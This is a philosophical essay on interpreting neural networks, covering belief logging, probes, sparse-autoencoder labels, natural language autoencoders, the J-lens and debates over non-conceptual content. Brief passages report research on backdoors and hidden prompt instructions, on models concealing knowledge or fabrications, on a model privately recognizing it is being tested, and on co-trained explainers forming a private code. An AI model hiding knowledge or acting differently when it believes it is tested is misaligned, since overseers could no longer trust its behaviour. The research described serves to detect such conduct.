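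Language models provide coarser evidence. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) divided models' weights into directions according to how sharply the average error rises when the weights change along each one. Removing the directions with the least effect on average error greatly reduced recitation of memorized text. It also made models worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to find facts in a supplied text. Recall therefore seems to use more specialized parts of the weights than reasoning does. However, the experiment separates abilities from one another, whereas Henry's case requires separating one fact from the rest.

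### Logging what a model believes

Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for interpreting a system in terms of beliefs, goals and similar states. These states are called propositional attitudes because each combines an attitude with a proposition. His main challenge for the field is thought logging, which would record as many of a system's attitudes as possible over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

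Such a log requires more than a list of active concepts, because a list leaves out how the concepts combine. Chalmers adds that it also leaves out the system's attitude to what it represents. A system that represents a war might believe that one has started, aim to start one, or suppose that there is one to work out what would follow. These states would lead to very different behaviour.

A complete log is probably impossible. If a system believes that Paris is in France, it arguably also believes endlessly many things like "either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese". Chalmers therefore suggests limiting the log to active judgments, to the most significant attitudes, or to those that answer a particular query. The same difficulty affects the language of thought. Egan notes that its defenders store only some beliefs as explicit sentences and treat the rest as dispositions, but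 don't explain well how a disposition comes to affect reasoning. So no plausible system stores all of its beliefs one by one, and it would be unfair to require this of neural networks.

Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs that are active at the moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from stored beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues were mainly concerned with stored beliefs, but their question about Clouseau involves both kinds, because it is about which stored beliefs became active and led to his conclusion. An extension that Chalmers calls reason logging is meant to answer such questions by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it.

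For active beliefs, the existing methods do fairly well in simple domains. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and then trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. The probes showed, for example, whether e4 held a black tile. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe indicated a white tile there, the network's moves better suited a board with a white tile on e4. This is good evidence that the network's representation of that square influences its moves.

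An ordinary probe has to be trained separately for each proposition. Feng and colleagues (2024) avoid this by building propositions out of parts. They work with short texts about who lives where and use three kinds of probe:

1. A name probe finds people, such as Greg, in the activations.
2. A country probe does the same for places, such as Italy.
3. A binding probe checks which name and country belong together, by comparing their activations in a "binding subspace", where items that belong together have similar values.

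The probes' results combine into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", so the same name probe can contribute to propositions about many countries, without a separate probe for every pair of name and country.

Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They tested three cases in which a model's answers no longer matched the text: instructions hidden in the prompt, planted faults called backdoors, and gender bias. The probes still tended to recover the content of the text. In such cases, a model may represent the right proposition but give a different answer, so the log would contain information that one couldn't get by asking the model.

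The probes cover only the types of name, place and relation that someone has chosen in advance. They detect what a model represents about the text it is processing, so they don't show how the weights store what it learned in training. The method also doesn't distinguish a belief from a goal. Chalmers points out that training a probe normally requires knowing which propositions are true, and there is no obvious equivalent for identifying a model's goals.

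## How much of an activation can be put into words?

Feng and colleagues' probes turn part of an activation into a sentence such as "Greg lives in Italy", but the researchers choose the possible names and countries in advance. Other methods let a language model choose the words. Even if such a method could describe every activation in English, that wouldn't show that activations are structured like English.

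We can describe the map of the church and the bridge in a sentence, although the map has no separate mark for "is north of". But something built like language can be hard to describe. Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, has separate signs that recur in many inscriptions, but nobody knows what the inscriptions mean. So if we struggle to put an activation into words, it may be unlike language, or we may not have learned to read it yet.

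### Labels for latents

A sparse autoencoder's latents come without labels. To label one automatically, researchers show a language model the texts on which the latent is most active, and the model writes a short description, such as "references to bridges". They then give another model this label and some new texts, and it predicts how active the latent is on each. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Bills and colleagues first automated labelling in 2023, for GPT-2's neurons, and Bricken and colleagues then applied it to latents.

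Few of the neuron labels discussed earlier captured even half of the variation in their neurons' activity. Labels for autoencoder latents tend to score well, but in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues also point out that a network may not use a feature even if we can describe it well.

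Labels based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts. The 100 on which it is most active are about bridges, and the other 900 are about unrelated things. An explainer given only the strongest examples labels the latent "bridges". If we test this label on 50 of the strongest examples and 50 texts where the latent is inactive, it is correct for all 100. If we choose the 50 active texts at random, only about five will be about bridges, and the label will be correct for about 55 of the 100 texts.

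Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment with BERT suggests that random directions can get convincing labels too. One likely reason is that the activations furthest along any direction have something in common, and similar activations often come from similar texts. A good label therefore needs to predict both weak and strong activations, and to do better than labels for random directions.

### Asking a model about an activation

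A latent's label describes what many texts have in common. Methods such as Patchscopes and SelfIE describe a single activation by copying it into another run of the same model, where it replaces a word in a prompt that asks what the word means. The model's continuation is the description. LatentQA instead trains a model to answer questions about activations in ordinary prose, using examples for which researchers already know the answers.

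The explainer can give a plausible answer that isn't based on the activation. Suppose an activation records only that a text is a French contract. If we ask where the parties live, the explainer might answer "Paris" because that is likely for a French contract. Testing it on an activation from an Italian contract wouldn't reveal this, since the answer might change to "Rome". We would need to compare activations from two French contracts that differ only in the city. If the answer is "Paris" both times, it probably didn't come from the activation.

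A natural language autoencoder (NLA) partially checks its own descriptions of activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes it as two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference between two activations.

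But a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true. If it mentions "a French contract for a flat in Lyon", the second copy can learn to ignore "Lyon", so inventing the city doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, raise the further problem that because the two copies train together, the second can adapt to unfounded claims from the first and even use them. In an extreme case, "a calm sea voyage" could become their code for a contract, and the phrase would then identify the activation without describing it.

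Reconstruction therefore isn't enough, and researchers also need cases where they know what the description should contain. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal a model's undisclosed knowledge, show whether a hint had misled it, and detect when it made something up without disclosing it. Their improved NLAs, which can use several layers and positions, did better on these tests and produced descriptions with fewer false claims. Results on every test improved early in training, but further training made some of them worse. We would expect this if a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being useful, though it doesn't show that a private code was responsible.

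### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces the dictionary with one direction per token that we described in the discussion of sparse autoencoders.

Suppose we slightly change an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The change passes through the later layers and affects the final activations at this token and those after it. For small changes the effect is roughly linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

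$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t.$$

They then multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to convert final activations into token scores. Each row of the result is the direction for one token. Averaging matters because an activation might lead to "spider" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so combinations of these directions may be able to rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only the part of an activation that can be rebuilt by adding a few directions, usually at most 25, in non-negative amounts. They call the set of these combinations the J-space. For example, suppose a layer with two units has the directions (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "legal" and (0.6, 0.8) for "poem", and we may use only one. The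 closest we can get to the activation (4, 3) is 4.8 times "poem", or (2.88, 3.84). This part accounts for $4.8^2/5^2$, or 92 per cent, of the activation's squared length. The rest, (1.12, −0.84), is outside the J-space.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part is much smaller, never explaining more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions could explain. About 25 token directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, but this doesn't mean the model was representing 25 separate ideas. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were among the top 25 at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after it had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet, so the animal directions seem to have represented the category together.

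This small part has large effects. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens detects "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps like this gave the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

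Swaps of the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model first represents the spider and then works out the number of legs, and that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain some of the answer "8". Gurnee and colleagues then found the hidden steps without the J-lens, using average activations, and split each result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the outside part from changing the J-space.

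Directions chosen for their effect on words unsurprisingly influence the model's output. The more informative finding is that the model also relies on them for steps that never appear in its output.

### What stays outside

Much of what the model does doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

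Something similar happens with character counts, which lie on a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared among the J-lens's top tokens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can put this content into words when a question requires it, but usually uses it in another form.

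Removing the ten most active token directions at each position barely reduced the model's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a supplied text. But it made translations, summaries and sonnets worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The strongest version of the removal reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to nearly zero.

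After excluding latents that simply drove the next word, Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15 per cent of a sparse autoencoder's latents lined up with a few token directions. One latent outside the J-space represented the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. The model isn't poised to mention this digit, but we can describe what the latent represents, so some content outside the J-space can be put into words.

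Some content may also be missing because the J-lens only has directions for single tokens. "Photosynthesis" takes several, so the lens shows only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill such gaps with a "template lens", which has directions for about 12,700 whole words. They derived each direction from activations just before the model would output the word. With this lens, they found "photosynthesis". They also changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German by replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" direction.

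They went further with an "oracle lens" for Haiku 4.5, which describes an activation in several short phrases. For example, after Haiku read about an overdose of a painkiller, the lens produced "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" Like an NLA, it has one model that writes descriptions and another that converts them back into directions. But the second model finishes training before the first starts learning to reconstruct activations, which makes the two less likely to develop a private code. The phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out differences between directions. NLAs reconstruct activations more accurately, but their descriptions are more likely to include invented details.

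The percentage of an activation that we can put into words therefore depends on the vocabulary, the method and the measure. The share of variance also isn't the same as the share of content, since the small part of the activation in the J-space had most of the effect in the swap experiments.

Different methods can also check each other. An NLA-based method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in test conversations as places where Claude Opus 4.6 privately recognized that it was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues scored all the flagged positions and a sample of the others by how strongly the J-lens pointed to "fictional" and "simulation". A randomly chosen flagged position had about an 85 per cent chance of scoring higher than an unflagged one. Most of the flags therefore probably reflect something in the activations, although both methods could be responding to fiction rather than to a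 test.

### Is the verbalizable part built like language?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, according to which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the researchers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

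Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global neuronal workspace theory, suggest that J-lens readings are "spiky", with a few tokens far above the rest, because a continuous system is imitating discrete symbols. They also objected that an early draft didn't show the sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace that the theory predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues later tested this by replacing the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually changing the proportions. In early layers the activation changed gradually too. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it usually stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This is some evidence that the contents are discrete, but the switching isn't specific to the J-space, because the rest of the activation switched almost as sharply.

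Some evidence also suggests that these contents can be recombined. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so several processes could use the same item. But such swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and numbers.

The representations that the J-lens labels with words may not themselves be words. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed the English word "big", and swapping it for "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. The "big" direction therefore isn't tied to saying an English word. Like a list of active latents, a J-lens reading also leaves out how its items combine, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether their method misses further structure.

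### What does the dog believe?

Even a label that predicts a latent perfectly may not give exactly the right content. Donald Davidson discusses a similar problem with animals in *Rational Animals* (1982). He asks whether a dog that chased a cat and is barking up an oak tree believes that the cat went up that oak. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, but believing that the cat went up the oldest tree seems to be a different belief. Davidson thought we can draw such distinctions only against a background of many other beliefs, such as beliefs about what trees are, and he doubted that dogs have them. He also argued, more controversially, that a creature needs language to have beliefs at all.

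Stich's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) raises a related puzzle. If a dog digs for a bone, we naturally say it believes there is a bone in the ground. But the dog doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, and might be just as happy with a rubber one. "Bone" seems too specific and "thing to chew" may be too general, so it is hard to find an English sentence for exactly what the dog believes.

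The same question applies to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. If the training data contained only one famous red suspension bridge, the latent might represent that particular bridge or any bridge of that kind. With a dog we mostly have behaviour to go on, and Davidson restricted his interpreter to such evidence. Chalmers contrasts this with David Lewis's version of the project, which starts from all the physical facts about a system. We are closer to Lewis's position with a language model, because we can record and change every activation. We could describe an imaginary red bridge in another city to the model and see whether the latent becomes active. But some labels might fit the results equally well in every test we can think of.

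A representation can also have definite content that no sentence expresses exactly. One of Chalmers's examples is a mouse's map-like representation of places. We could specify its content with a spatial structure, or with the set of all possible worlds in which the map is accurate. If no English sentence matches that content exactly, the problem may be our way of describing it.

We can add words to test whether we lack the vocabulary for some content or the content is of a different kind. We could invent a word for exactly the things the dog treats as bones, just as the template lens added a direction for "photosynthesis". If the new word lets us predict what the dog or the model will do, we were probably missing a word. But adding words doesn't make the representation itself more like language. Numerals already describe the length of a line exactly, yet the model represents that length along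 a curve.

Sometimes we can't yet tell which problem we have. In the experiment with countries and numbers, none of the 48 swaps of number words worked at normal strength, whereas 42 of the 48 country swaps did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that it may represent them there along directions that don't match the tokens. Only the second would be a problem of vocabulary. (Whether content that is hard to put into words is also non-conceptual is a further question, which "Does distributed coding make neural states non-conceptual?" covers.)

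## Does distributed coding make neural states non-conceptual?

A tree with 70 rings carries the information that it is 70 years old although it has no concept of a year, whereas a person needs that concept to believe that she is 70. In *The nonconceptual content of experience*, Crane uses this contrast to define non-conceptual content as content that a state can have even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify that content.

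Gareth Evans introduced the idea of non-conceptual content in 1982 to describe the information that the senses supply before a person thinks about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), Christopher Peacocke gave the most developed account of such content. He specifies how things look to someone by stating, for each point around her that she can visually discriminate, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity and colour. Her experience is correct if her real surroundings match this description, which Peacocke calls a scenario. She doesn't need the concept of a surface to have the experience.

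A scenario doesn't capture everything about how things look. A square tilted by 45 degrees can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, even though every point stays the same. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer of content for the symmetries the perceiver sees. This layer is also non-conceptual, because someone can see a symmetry without having the concept of symmetry.

Crane, following the philosopher Adrian Cussins, holds that the concepts relevant to the definition are the ones that specify how a state presents the world. They describe the state's content, not its vehicle. A network's states therefore don't fit the definition merely because we describe an activation vector with concepts like "unit" and "dot product", which the network presumably lacks. A person thinking about Vienna is also in a brain state that only a neuroscientist could describe, but she still needs a concept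 of Vienna to have that thought.

### The state view and the content view

Suppose a baby and an adult both see a blue ball, and the adult also believes that the ball is blue. Heck pointed out in 2000 that "non-conceptual" could mean two things. On the state view, seeing and believing may have the same content, but believing that the ball is blue requires the concept of blue, while seeing that it is blue does not. On the content view, the baby's experience and the adult's belief have different kinds of content. For example, the experience might have a scenario as its content, while the belief has a content made of concepts.

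Most arguments for non-conceptual content start from the concepts a perceiver doesn't need, so they seem to support only the state view. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that the state view is not enough on its own, because it doesn't explain why believing requires concepts and seeing doesn't. A difference in content is a natural explanation, but not the only possible one. You need a licence to drive to Leeds but not to go by train, although the destination is the same. Similarly, believing might require concepts because of how people use beliefs in reasoning. The encyclopedia entry replies that we would still have to explain why that use requires concepts.

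*Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* proposes a different test, on which a state is conceptual only if being in it involves exercising the relevant concepts. Having those concepts might be only a background condition for being in the state. Similarly, you need an address to open a German bank account, but you can't learn from this requirement what a bank account is or how much money is in it.

A companion piece, *Yes, We Can*, uses this test to argue from the state view to the content view. Suppose Mary Jane believes that her neighbour is Peter Parker and that Spiderman is a superhero, but doesn't know that Peter Parker is Spiderman. She isn't justified in concluding that her neighbour is a superhero. To reflect this, the contents we ascribe to her must be as fine-grained as the concepts she reasons with. An experience doesn't involve exercising concepts in this way, so there is less reason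 to give it a content made of concepts, and a scenario fits better with how things look.

This argument depends on wanting an account of content to explain how perception justifies beliefs and to describe conscious experience accurately. Neither aim clearly applies to an activation in the middle of a network, so someone who wants to show that the activation has a special kind of content would need a different argument.

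### The Generality Constraint

Evans also described what makes thought conceptual. When someone thinks that $a$ is $F$, he argued, she exercises two separable abilities. One is the ability to think of $a$, which she could equally use to think that $a$ is $G$ or $H$. The other is her grasp of what it is to be $F$, which she could equally use in thoughts about other things. So if she can think

$$Fa \quad \text{and} \quad Gb,$$

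she can also think

$$Ga \quad \text{and} \quad Fb.$$

Under the Generality Constraint, a thinker can think of any object she has a concept of as having any property she has a concept of. Someone with concepts of 20 people and 30 properties can therefore think 600 simple thoughts, and a concept of one more person gives her 30 new ones.

The generality constraint resembles the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks couldn't explain. But *Varieties of the generality constraint* points out that philosophers use the constraint for different purposes. Evans applied it to theories of human thought, while others treat it as a criterion for whether a creature has conceptual thought at all. On the second use, a network that can represent that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John lacks concepts, so it isn't a counterexample to the constraint.

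Infants may fail the test. In one experiment, infants who had got used to a rotating screen looked longer when it seemed to pass through a solid object behind it, so they apparently represented the hidden object. If infants can use this representation only to track objects, it isn't general enough to count as conceptual. But the experiment doesn't show that its use is so limited, and some psychologists describe the same behaviour as the beginning of an object concept.

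Heck argued for the content view in 2007 on the grounds that beliefs meet the constraint, perceptions don't, and the kind of content we should ascribe to a state depends on which generalizations are true of it. Duhau doubts that any reading of the constraint makes the first two claims true in an interesting way. Perceptions fail by definition if only concepts count as the things that recombine. If other contents count too, perceptions may meet the constraint, since anyone who can see a red square and a green circle can presumably see a green square and a red circle.

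The items in Thorpe's semi-local code for coloured shapes also recur in different combinations, but few people would say that eight on-off units have concepts. Recombination may be necessary for conceptual thought, but it isn't sufficient unless the system also does something like thinking with the combinations.

### More shades than concepts

Evans's other argument begins with how much detail we perceive. People can tell apart far more shades of red than they have concepts for. Someone might see that two colour chips, red₂₇ and red₂₉, are different but be able to judge only that both are red. If her experience represents the exact shades, its content goes beyond her concepts.

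The philosopher John McDowell replies that she does have concepts for the shades. While looking at the first chip, she can think that it is coloured *thus*, or that it has *that shade*. These demonstrative concepts are as fine-grained as the experience.

There are two main objections to this reply. The first is that a concept must be reusable, so she would need to be able to recognize the shade later. But people's memory for shades is coarser than their ability to tell shades apart, so they can see red₂₇ clearly and still be unable to pick it out from similar shades a moment later. Some of McDowell's defenders relax or drop the recognition requirement. The second objection, from Heck, is that I can think "that shade" only because I already see the shade, so the thought can't give my experience its content. Bill Brewer, who shares McDowell's view, answers that the experience consists partly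 in having the demonstrative thought, rather than causing it.

Even if McDowell is right, he has shown only that people have concepts for everything they see. The claim that perception is conceptual is stronger, because it implies that nobody could have those experiences without the concepts.

The argument seems to suit neural networks. Laakso and Cottrell trained colour networks with only five colour names as outputs, but the hidden layers could arrange 627 samples by similarity. But the memory objection may be weaker for a transformer than for a person, because a transformer can compare a new activation with the stored results of earlier ones.

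How finely a code distinguishes values has little to do with whether it is distributed. A single unit whose activation rises smoothly with temperature is a fully local code, yet it can represent more temperatures than we have words for. A distributed code with sixteen on-off patterns can represent at most sixteen shades of color, and we could easily name each of them.

### Concepts built from something smaller

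Smolensky's idea of a *subconceptual* level links networks to non-conceptual content more directly. In his coffee example, the units stood for features such as a burnt smell. These contents are smaller than the concept of coffee, but they can still be concepts, just as "unmarried" is a concept even though it is part of what "bachelor" means. The burnt smell would be a non-conceptual content only if the system could represent it without having any concept of it.

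Later evidence also makes it less clear that a network's contents lie below the level of concepts. Single neurons in language models often respond to a mixture of things, but some directions over many neurons track familiar things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If those directions are what carry the content, the individual neurons may have no contents of their own.

In *The connectionist construction of concepts*, Cussins (1990) argues that classical cognitive science explains thinking by relations between concepts, and that this doesn't suit Smolensky's version of connectionism. He wants to explain how concepts arise from something non-conceptual. In *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, Cussins (1992) develops an idea he finds in Evans, that we can specify a content by a creature's abilities instead of by the things it refers to.

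For example, someone sees a coffee mug as full. The mug and the coffee determine whether she is right, but how the mug appears to her depends on what she knows how to do with it, such as reaching for it, following it as it moves and noticing when it changes. A theorist can specify the content by listing these abilities, although the perceiver isn't thinking about them and doesn't need concepts of them.

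Concepts would then develop as the abilities become more general. A child who can reach for the mug only from her chair has know-how tied to one position. If she can find it from anywhere in the house, remember it when it is out of sight and use it for several purposes, she is closer to thinking of it as an object that exists independently of her. Cussins says he is showing only that such a theory is possible, not that it is true.

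If Cussins is right, distributed coding doesn't make a network's states permanently non-conceptual. The same network could start with abilities that work in only a few situations and later acquire more general ones, while still representing things as patterns over many units. The account is harder to apply to a language model, which has no hands or eyes. One could count appropriately continuing a text about a mug as a relevant ability, but his examples concern acting on the mug itself.

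Another reason to call some states non-conceptual is that they are cut off from general reasoning. Stephen Stich discussed such states in 1978 and called them *subdoxastic*, or below the level of belief. English speakers seem to have information about grammar that guides how they understand sentences, but most couldn't state the rules, and the rules don't combine with their other beliefs to produce new conclusions. Similarly, the early stages of vision mark places where brightness changes sharply, which David Marr's theory calls zero-crossings, but few people have a concept of a zero-crossing.

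Raftopoulos and Müller went further in 2006, claiming that being cut off in this way is both necessary and sufficient for non-conceptual content. Experiments with bananas raise a problem for the necessity claim. When people adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey, they made it slightly blue, because a truly grey banana still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas evidently influenced what they saw. But someone with no concept of a banana or of that exact colour could have the same kind of colour experience, so the experience could be non-conceptual without being cut off.

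This criterion also doesn't depend on whether a code is distributed. In a transformer, an early layer receives nothing from later layers while the model processes a given token, so later processing can influence it only through text the model has already written. This is true whether the early layer uses one unit per item or spreads every item over all its units. Content can also become accessible or inaccessible, as the line-length experiment showed.

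### Davies's argument for a language of thought

Martin Davies thought that concepts and distributed networks fit together badly. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, he argues from our everyday view of concepts and inference to a language of thought. The argument depends on a requirement called causal systematicity, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains. Applied to the concept of a dog, it goes roughly as follows:

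1. Someone who has the concept can infer that Fido is an animal from the thought that Fido is a dog, and she can make the same inference about Rex and any other dog.
2. If these inferences come from her grasp of one concept, they have a common cause. A separate mechanism for each dog would be more like a list of memorized answers.
3. A single mechanism can respond to all these thoughts only if they share a property that sets it off.
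4. A property that goes with a certain meaning and determines what a state causes is a syntactic property, like the shape of a word. So her thoughts have a syntax, as sentences do.

Davies denied that distributed networks meet the condition in step 3, because of Smolensky's coffee example. If the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the pattern for coffee in a can, the two cases share no pattern that could trigger a single mechanism.

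But patterns can differ on every unit and still share a property that affects the rest of the network. As we saw, (5, 0) and (1, 3) have the same value along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a later unit that reads this direction responds to both in the same way. A language model's patterns for coffee could share such a property even though they are distributed, and we have to find out by experiment whether they do.

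Budding instead replies that language models don't need identical patterns, because their embedding layer places words with similar meanings close together, and similar inputs tend to go through similar processing. She treats this as a weaker version of Davies's condition. It is weaker because closeness doesn't guarantee a common mechanism, since two nearby vectors can fall on opposite sides of a later unit's threshold. Davies's original condition is also easier to meet at the input than Budding suggests. In a typical transformer, the token for "coffee" starts with the same learned vector wherever it occurs, and context changes it in later layers. But this vector belongs to a word and not to a meaning, so "bank" starts with the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution.

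Budding recommends testing for a common cause by intervention. If one mechanism produces all of a network's answers about the Eiffel Tower, changing it should change them all, but if the network memorized each answer separately, changing one should not affect the others. She cites Meng and colleagues' edits, which carried over to paraphrases. That is some evidence of a common cause, although such edits may not carry over to prompts that begin with the city.

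I think step 4 is the weakest part of Davies's argument. Suppose a library puts a blue sticker on every book about dogs, and a machine sends all books with that sticker to the same shelf. The sticker marks the book's subject and determines where it is shelved, but a collection of stickers has no grammar. Davies's argument gives us reason to expect shared properties where there are concepts, but it doesn't show that these properties combine like words.

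### The argument from distribution

We can now state the argument that distributed coding makes neural states non-conceptual:

1. A content is conceptual only if it is made of constituents that can recur in other contents.
2. Distributed vehicles have no constituents that can recur in other vehicles.
3. So the contents of distributed vehicles are not conceptual.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because step 1 is about contents and step 2 is about vehicles. The argument needs the further premise that a vehicle can carry a content made of recurring constituents only if the vehicle has matching constituents.

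Gödel numbers and Chalmers's compressed sentences, both discussed earlier, are counterexamples to this premise, even if they don't show that such codes can do everything thought can do. They are also a problem for anyone who defends the premise with the systematicity argument, which says it would be a mystery how a system could recombine contents without recombining parts of its vehicles.

The extra premise also has little to do with distribution. A local code could use one unit for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John". Neither unit has parts, so the premise would make their contents non-conceptual too. Any fault in this code would be its lack of structure. A tensor product network has more structure, even though it spreads the same two thoughts over shared units, because one can recover the representation of John and put it in a different role.

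Step 1 has problems of its own. Crane argues that structured content is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be conceptual. It isn't sufficient because Marr's theory gives early visual states contents with constituents, including one for zero-crossings, and these states were supposed to be clear examples of non-conceptual states. Crane's case against necessity is that someone who sees that the sun is shining and believes her eyes seems to believe exactly what she sees. If what she sees has no conceptual constituents, it is hard to understand how what she believes could have them. This half of the case is less secure, since a supporter of the content view would reply that the two contents are only closely related. But it challenges the claim that conceptual content has to be structured, which step 1 needs.

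Step 2 depends on what we count as a constituent. Fodor and McLaughlin require constituents to be physically present in the whole, which rules out the components of a vector, but van Gelder's functional composition allows them. Aydede argues in *Language of Thought* that physical presence was never essential to a language of thought, so networks that explain systematicity would be a new kind of language of thought. On this view, step 2 is false of tensor products. An activation can be decomposed in many ways, and one could object that none is privileged, but we can sometimes show which parts the later layers use.

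Transformers make step 2 doubtful even on the strict standard, because they keep a separate activation vector for each token. The vectors for "Alice" and "Bob" may each be distributed over all the units of a layer, but they are still separate from each other, just as the two words are in a written sentence.

### Between a sentence and a picture

The argument also assumes that a vehicle either has reusable constituents or doesn't, but some representations, such as maps, fall in between. Someone who can use a map to represent that the church is north of the bridge can also move its marks to represent that the bridge is north of the church.

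Camp pointed out that a map can't represent the church as having just any property. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on Shea's work, gives the example of contour lines. Once the closeness of the lines represents how steep the land is, it can't also represent something unrelated, such as who owns the land.

It isn't obvious whether a creature that thought only in maps would meet the Generality Constraint. To meet it, the creature must be able to think of any object it can think about as having any property it can think about. If the only properties it can think about are locations, it passes easily. Suppose it also has a separate system that remembers which foods are bitter. If it can represent that a berry is by the river and that a nut is bitter, but not that the berry is bitter, it now fails, although its maps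 haven't changed. So whether a thinker meets the constraint depends on how well its representations work together, which can't be determined from the format of a single representation.

Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that analogue magnitude states fail the Generality Constraint. These states are the rough estimates of number, duration and distance that animals and people make without counting or measuring. How well they can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio of the quantities. Suppose a pigeon can tell 10 pecks from 20 and 11 from 22, but not 10 from 11. It can apparently represent that 10 is fewer than 20 and that 11 is fewer than 22, but it can't combine its representations of 10 and 11 to represent that 10 is fewer than 11.

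If the pigeon's states for 10 and 11 overlap almost completely, the imprecision is in the states themselves, not in the pigeon's ability to use them, so more time with the same states wouldn't help. This differs from when people misunderstand complicated sentences, which Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed on limited memory, because a person can work through such a sentence with pencil and paper. The approximate character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be imprecise in the same way as the pigeon's states.

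The imprecision doesn't come from distribution either. A single noisy unit whose activation rose with the number of pecks would also be imprecise. Numerals avoid this because "10" and "11" are clearly distinct, but a distributed code could also give neighbouring numbers clearly distinct patterns.

### How the answer depends on what a concept is

For Evans, having a concept is having an ability that can be used in different thoughts. Someone who can think of a particular church, for example, can use that same ability in other thoughts about it. A distributed network could have separable abilities of this kind even if we can't assign each one its own units. We would test for them by checking what the network can do with new combinations. The structure of the states that carry its content would be at most indirect evidence.

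For Fodor, a concept is an item in the mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now usually treat concepts this way, as a type of mental representation rather than as abilities. Someone who thinks about birds on different occasions uses an item of the same type each time. On this view, whether distributed neural states are conceptual depends directly on their vehicles, and specifically on whether a direction in activation space can be such an item.

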